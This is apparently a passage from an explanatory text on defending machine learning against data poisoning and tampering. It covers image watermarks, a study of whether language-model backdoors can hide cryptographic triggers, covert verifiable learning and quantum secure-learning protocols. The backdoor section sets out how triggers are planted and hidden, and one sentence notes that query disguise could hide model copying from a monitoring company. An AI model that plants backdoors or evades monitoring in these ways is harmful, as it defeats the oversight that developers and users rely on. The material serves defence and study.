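The key is a list of numbers, one for each pixel. Suppose a four-pixel picture has brightness values (0.5, 0.2, 0.4, 0.3) and the key is (1, −1, −1, 1). Multiplying each value by its key number and adding the results gives 0.2. To mark the picture, the owner adds 0.1 times the key, which gives (0.6, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4) and raises the sum to 0.6. In a large picture, the positive and negative terms largely cancel unless the owner has added the mark, so a high sum reveals the mark.

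The mark must cover enough pixels to stand out from this natural variation. For a picture with d pixels, each changed by at most ε, the required number is

(1/ε) √(2d ln(1/ω))

A marked picture then has a higher sum than an unmarked one with probability above 1 − 2ω. For a 512 × 512 picture, with ε = 0.03 and ω = 0.01, this requires about 52,000 pixels, or a fifth of the picture. If the owner adds the mark and the poison together but on separate pixels, about 10,000 are enough.

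In the proposed scheme, a research lab registers with the owner and receives the key over a secure connection. The lab can then detect the mark and run the owner's program to remove the harmful changes. Anyone who obtains the key could mark other pictures, so Zhu and colleagues add an HMAC tag under a second key. The scheme helps only with alterations that the owner is willing to disclose, because a malicious contributor has no reason to add a mark.

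### Can an attacker hide a trigger behind a key?

An attacker could also use a secret key, to build a backdoor that responds only to inputs that pass a secret test, much as only a valid tag passes a MAC check. The attacker could then produce as many new triggers as they wanted, and even a defender who had seen a thousand of them couldn't recognise the next one.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that an attacker can't poison data to plant a backdoor whose secret trigger test a defender is unable to learn. In the paper's setting, the attacker uses the secret test to label each training example as a trigger or not, and the model has to learn the test from these labels. If training succeeds, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the test equally well. The attacker's own training will fail if the test is too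 hard for anyone to learn from examples.

Kaneko compared an easy secret with a hard one. Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, each number was multiplied by its own secret weight, and the list was a trigger if the sum of the results left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. For example, in a shortened list of two numbers, 10 and 3, with weights 200 and 900, the sum is 4,700 and the remainder is 604, so the list is a trigger. Changing the 3 to a 4 makes the remainder 480, so the list is no longer a trigger.

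The table shows how often four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters distinguished triggers from other inputs after training with 10,000 triggers. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Secret rule | Attacker's model, training examples | Attacker's model, new examples | Defender's model, new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| one position | 90% to 94% | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
| 16 weights | 82% to 87% | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% |

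Under the hard rule, the attacker's models memorised many of their examples but did no better than guessing on new ones. With only 16 weights, this test shows that ordinary training fails on such a rule, but other methods might succeed. Kaneko also tested three published backdoors, based on sentence structure, writing style and word statistics. In each case the defender recognised triggers about as well as the attacker's model did.

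In the argument, the defender already has examples labelled as triggers or not. These may be the hardest thing to get, because the weights don't come with a list of triggers. Kaneko used an existing search method to find inputs that set off the backdoor. When the trigger was a combination of up to eight words, the defender could still learn the rule this way, though longer combinations required more samples. With ten words, most attempts failed.

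Learning the rule is also of limited use to a defender who has the model and knows the harmful response, because they can already test any input by running the model on it. Kaneko says the result doesn't cover detecting an unknown backdoor, finding a first trigger or removing the behaviour. Signed archives could help with these problems, because after an incident the hospital could go back to exactly the samples used in training and search them for the poisoned ones.

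The proof also assumes that the secret enters the model only through the labels and that the training inputs resemble those that later trigger the backdoor. It therefore doesn't cover an attacker who designs training inputs around the key. Some of the poisoned documents in Hu and colleagues' experiments describe the planted behaviour in words instead of giving labelled examples, so the proof doesn't obviously apply to them.

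A cloud company can also plant a secret through the weights and the random numbers used in training, since it controls both. Earlier researchers have built cryptographic backdoors each way. Kaneko's result therefore limits what a hospital's staff or a dishonest data contributor can hide, but not what the company can hide. To rule out these routes, the hospital has to fix the starting weights and the random seed in advance and require a proof that the company used them.

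## Can a learner trust samples requested over a hostile channel?

So far, the hospital had all its labelled scans before training began. Sometimes a learner instead chooses the inputs and asks someone else for the labels. Suppose the hospital wants to predict from a tumour's mutations whether a certain drug will work. It asks an outside laboratory to test the drug on cells with chosen combinations of mutations and report whether the drug killed them. An intermediary reads the questions and answers and may change the answers.

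If the source shares a key with the hospital, the hospital can use a message authentication code (MAC) to detect any changed answer. The MAC has to cover the question too, or the intermediary could swap two answers. But many instruments have no key, and the hospital may distrust the laboratory employee who writes down the results. If that employee holds the key, they can compute a valid MAC for a false result.

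Canetti and Karchmer (2021) address this case in *Covert Learning* with the example of a biologist who has to quarantine and rely on an untrusted colleague to record her results. With what they call covert verifiable learning, she almost always either gets a good model or detects the colleague's lies and stops. The colleague learns neither the relationship she discovers nor what kind of model she was looking for.

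### Questions mixed with tests

The hospital first needs some random combinations of mutations whose results it already knows from a source it trusts. It keeps these examples private and proceeds in rounds:

1. It secretly tosses a coin.
2. On heads, it sends the questions it wants answered, disguised as random combinations.
3. On tails, it sends some of its private examples and compares the answers with the known results.
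4. If any of these answers is wrong, it stops.

The coin tosses are a key that only the checker holds, like the secret audit schedule for training steps. To deceive the hospital, the intermediary has to lie in every learning round and in no test round. If it can't tell the two apart, it has to guess every toss, which succeeds about once in a million attempts over 20 rounds. One honest learning round is enough to defeat the deception because the hospital uses its private examples to measure how much each pattern it finds matters, and patterns that came from false answers get little weight.

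### Disguising a question

Suppose there are four possible mutations, and the drug works if exactly one of mutations 1 and 3 is present. The hospital doesn't know this rule and wants to ask about cells with only mutation 1, written 1000. In simplified form, the disguise works as follows, with all sums modulo 2:

1. The hospital asks about random combinations. The drug works on 0110 and on 1101, so both answers are 1.
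2. It secretly selects some of these combinations, here both, and adds them digit by digit to get 1011.
3. It flips a few random digits. Here it flips the second, which gives 1111.
4. It adds its real question, 1000, and sends the result, 0111.
5. The laboratory answers 1. The hospital adds the two earlier answers and gets 1 + 1 + 1 = 1, so the drug works on cells with only mutation 1.

The flipped digit did no harm because mutation 2 doesn't affect the drug. Flipping the first or third digit would have given the wrong answer, so the method for more complicated rules combines many answers instead of relying on one.

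The flips make the disguise hard to remove. Without them, an observer could use ordinary algebra to look for the selected combinations. The flips turn that search into learning parity with noise (LPN), the problem of finding secret bits from many sums of those bits when some of the sums are wrong. Canetti and Karchmer assume that no efficient method can even distinguish such sums from random bits.

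The main result covers decision trees, which drug researchers often use to relate a molecule's structure to its effects. The learner's error is at most four times that of the best tree of limited size, plus a small margin. If the best tree is wrong 5% of the time, the learner could be wrong slightly over 20% of the time.

### What the guarantee requires

For decision trees, the proof assumes that solving LPN with n secret bits takes more than about 2^√n steps. According to *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026), an algorithm from 2003 solves it in about 2^(n/log n) steps. For n = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, the algorithm takes about 2^750 steps and the proof requires only that solving LPN take more than 2^100, so the algorithm doesn't threaten the assumption. But no one has proved that LPN is hard. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN*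 (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists among the central open questions whether typical LPN problems are as hard as the worst cases of some other problem. The theoretical attack that Anthropic announced in November 2026 affects only lattice-based encryption, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), and LPN is not a lattice problem.

The private examples are the hardest requirement to meet. Each test round uses as many of them as there are questions in a learning round, so the hospital needs a large supply of results it already trusts. The hospital still gains from asking the laboratory, because the method is meant for relationships that nobody can learn efficiently from random examples alone.

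Canetti and Karchmer also give a version for examples that everyone knows in advance. The hospital disguises these too and checks whether the answers agree with the known results more often than chance would explain. This works only for relationships that can be expressed as a limited number of rules of the form "if all of these conditions hold". The number of questions per round also grows at least as fast as the fourth power of the number of features, so 100 mutations would require about 100 million questions, ignoring constant factors. A computer might answer that many, but a laboratory could hardly run that many experiments.

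If only a few mutations matter and the private examples stay secret permanently, the hospital needs no assumption about LPN. It takes a private example, changes one mutation at random and asks for the new result. If the result differs from the known one, that mutation matters. The intermediary sees only random combinations, and some of them are unchanged private examples whose known results let the hospital detect false answers. This version is secure even against an intermediary with unlimited computing power.

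All versions with verification require an experiment to give the same result every time it is repeated. In a real laboratory, one honest mistake in a test round with private examples would stop the procedure, so the hospital would have to allow some errors. Canetti and Karchmer proved their results mathematically and did not run the method on data.

Someone copying a commercial AI model by sending it many questions could also misuse this disguise to hide the copying from the company that monitors those questions.

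A learner can avoid the LPN assumption by using several laboratories. In *Locally Covert Learning* (Holmgren and Jawale, 2023), the learner spreads its questions over the laboratories, and its aim stays hidden unless someone watches all of them. The number of questions grows exponentially with the number of laboratories.

### Questions sent as quantum states

*Covert Quantum Learning* (Anand, Caro and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to quantum data without assuming that any mathematical problem is hard. It separates two kinds of secrecy that Canetti and Karchmer combined: strategy-covertness, which hides what the learner is trying to find out, and target-covertness, which hides the thing it is learning about.

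An example without quantum data shows how target-covertness can work. Suppose the hospital is looking for a rule like the one above, but with 20 mutations. There are 2^20 possible rules, and each independent public example halves that number, so ten examples leave 1,024. The hospital finds the right rule with up to 1,024 private questions about overall statistics, while an observer has a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing it.

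To achieve strategy-covertness, the learner can ask the source for random measurements and decide afterwards what to calculate from them, so the measurements don't reveal which calculation the learner will make.

Anand and colleagues' protocols for detecting tampering use a quantum state that contains every possible input at once. The source marks each input with a plus or minus sign, depending on its label. The learner compares a sample of the returned states with ordinary answers from a private source, so it still needs trusted answers, as the hospital did.

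To hide the labels, the learner adds its own secret signs before sending the state and removes them after it returns. Suppose there are two inputs and the learner's signs are (+, +) or (+, −) with equal probability. Whether the source's signs are (+, +) or (+, −), the state comes back with (+, +) or (+, −) with equal probability, so someone who sees only the returning states learns nothing about the labels.

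| Protocol | Detects altered states from | Keeps the labels secret from |
|---|---|---|
| secret random signs | any adversary | an adversary that can access only the returning states |
| entangled states | an adversary that can access both directions but has no quantum memory and uses the same strategy each time | the same kind of adversary, if it extracts information often enough for the learner to notice |

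An adversary that sees the outgoing state can read the learner's signs without disturbing them. The second protocol therefore entangles the outgoing state with one that the learner keeps. Measuring the outgoing state then damages the entanglement, which the learner can detect.

No protocol of this kind can keep the labels secret from every adversary. An adversary with enough quantum memory can store the learner's state and send its own to the source. For some kinds of rule, including the one with mutations 1 and 3, a single returned state reveals the whole rule. The adversary can then answer the learner's question correctly, so the learner gets correct data and doesn't notice the attack.

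Anand and colleagues proved that their protocols preserve an exponential quantum advantage for two standard problems in quantum computing. For problems with a smaller advantage, the extra checks can take so many questions that the learner might as well use its private source alone. The researchers did not test the protocols on quantum hardware.

### Labels carried by single qubits

*Quantum secure learning with classical samples* (Song, Lim and colleagues, 2019) proposes a protocol that needs much less quantum hardware. The inputs remain ordinary data, and only the label is sent as a qubit, the quantum version of a bit. A qubit can be in the state 0 or 1, or in one of two equal combinations of these, called + and −. A measurement can distinguish either 0 from 1 or + from −. The wrong measurement gives a random result and destroys the original state.

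1. The learner randomly picks one of the four states.
2. If it has picked 0 or 1, it sends the qubit with a real input. If it has picked + or −, it sends a random input that it won't use for training.
3. The source flips a 0 or 1 if the label is 1, and leaves it alone if the label is 0. It returns + and − unchanged.
4. The learner measures each returned qubit. From a 0 or 1 it reads the label, and from a + or − it checks that nothing has changed.

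An intruder doesn't know which qubits are tests. If it measures whether a test qubit is 0 or 1, the learner gets the wrong result for that qubit half the time. An intruder that measures 20 test qubits this way has about a 1 in a million chance of causing no wrong results.

However, the test doesn't detect an intruder that flips labels. Flipping swaps 0 and 1 but leaves + and − unchanged, so the source can write labels this way without disturbing the test qubits.

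| What the intruder does to the returning qubits | Labels | Test qubits |
|---|---|---|
| asks "0 or 1?" | all correct | half fail |
| asks "+ or −?" | half wrong | all pass |
| exchanges 0 and 1 | all wrong | all pass |

The inputs travel in readable form, so an intruder could flip only the labels of scans that show small tumours. Song and colleagues assume that the share of wrong labels equals the share of failed tests, since the intruder can't tell label qubits from test qubits. But an intruder that treats every qubit the same way can still damage the labels without affecting the tests. A learner could detect this damage by asking about inputs whose labels it already knows, as Canetti and Karchmer do.

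### The limits on sample size

Song and colleagues also want to stop the intruder from learning the model. Quantum physics forbids perfect copies of an unknown qubit, and they assume that the best copying device makes two copies that are each wrong a sixth of the time. If the learner and the intruder both want the labels, at least one of them gets a sixth of the labels wrong. The learner stops if too many tests fail. Otherwise, it tries to collect enough samples to learn the model but too few for an intruder with worse data to do the same.

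The lower limit comes from standard learning theory. To choose among H possible models and end up with an error of at most ε, except with probability δ, a learner with correct labels needs at most

(1/ε) ln(H/δ)

samples. If a share η of the labels is wrong, the corresponding number is

2 ln(2H/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

With a million possible models, an error of 5% and a 1% chance of failure, the first formula gives about 370 samples. The second, with a sixth of the labels wrong, gives about 34,400. The learner would have to finish after a number of samples between these limits.

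Wrong labels account for a factor of only 2.25 in the gap, since the second formula gives about 15,300 even with no wrong labels. The rest comes from switching formulas. Both formulas give numbers that are sufficient for learning, but an intruder might succeed with fewer. The proof refers to the smallest number that would be enough for the intruder, and Song and colleagues leave a practical way of calculating the upper limit as an open problem. A learner therefore can't yet use 34,400 as a safe limit.

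They proved their results under these assumptions and designed a circuit for the source, but they neither simulated nor built the protocol.

Bang, Lee and Jeong (2015), in *Protocol for secure quantum machine learning at a distant place*, simulated an earlier protocol that uses similar test qubits, in which a distant partner teaches a quantum device to perform a task. The device stops learning only when its last 100 trials have all succeeded, so interference delays it. For a single-qubit task, learning took 478 trials on average. It took about 1,750 when an intruder altered 10% of the particles carrying the device's attempts, and about 277,000 when the intruder altered 30%.

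The learner could notice such a delay even if every test qubit passed. But the simulations assumed noise-free channels, and a noisy channel would presumably cause delays too. To detect someone who impersonates each partner to the other, Bang and colleagues rely on a starting state that only the two partners know, which amounts to a key they already share.

### Is quantum key distribution enough?

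Quantum key distribution lets two parties agree on a secret key by exchanging qubits. They compare some of their measurements and discard the key if an eavesdropper has disturbed too many. The hospital could use such a key to encrypt its labelled samples. Song and colleagues argue that this doesn't make learning secure, because an adversary can still disrupt samples it can't read. Their argument combines three different aims.

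A MAC detects disruption, which encryption alone doesn't, and the two parties can use part of their shared key for it. With the one-time tag described earlier, the protection doesn't depend on the adversary's computing power. Using a fresh 16-byte β for each of a million scans takes 16 megabytes of key.

No key can stop an adversary from disrupting the exchange by cutting the cable or corrupting every message. Song and colleagues' protocol has the same weakness, since an adversary can make the learner stop by disturbing enough test qubits.

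Encryption denies the intruder usable samples. If the key is as long as the data and the parties use it only once, the intruder learns nothing from the encrypted samples except their total size. A million CT slices would need a 524-gigabyte key, so the parties would more likely use AES with a short key and rely on the cipher's security. Song and colleagues' protocol aims only to give the intruder worse labels than the learner, and it leaves the inputs readable.

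Quantum key distribution requires the two parties to authenticate the messages in which they compare measurements, using a short starting key or signatures. Otherwise someone between them could agree on a separate key with each, as in the attack on Diffie-Hellman. Quantum key distribution therefore can't help a hospital whose laboratory has no way to authenticate anything. Song and colleagues' protocol can't help either, because it requires the source to write its labels onto qubits. Canetti and Karchmer's method needs only a source that answers ordinary questions and a hospital that already knows some of the answers.
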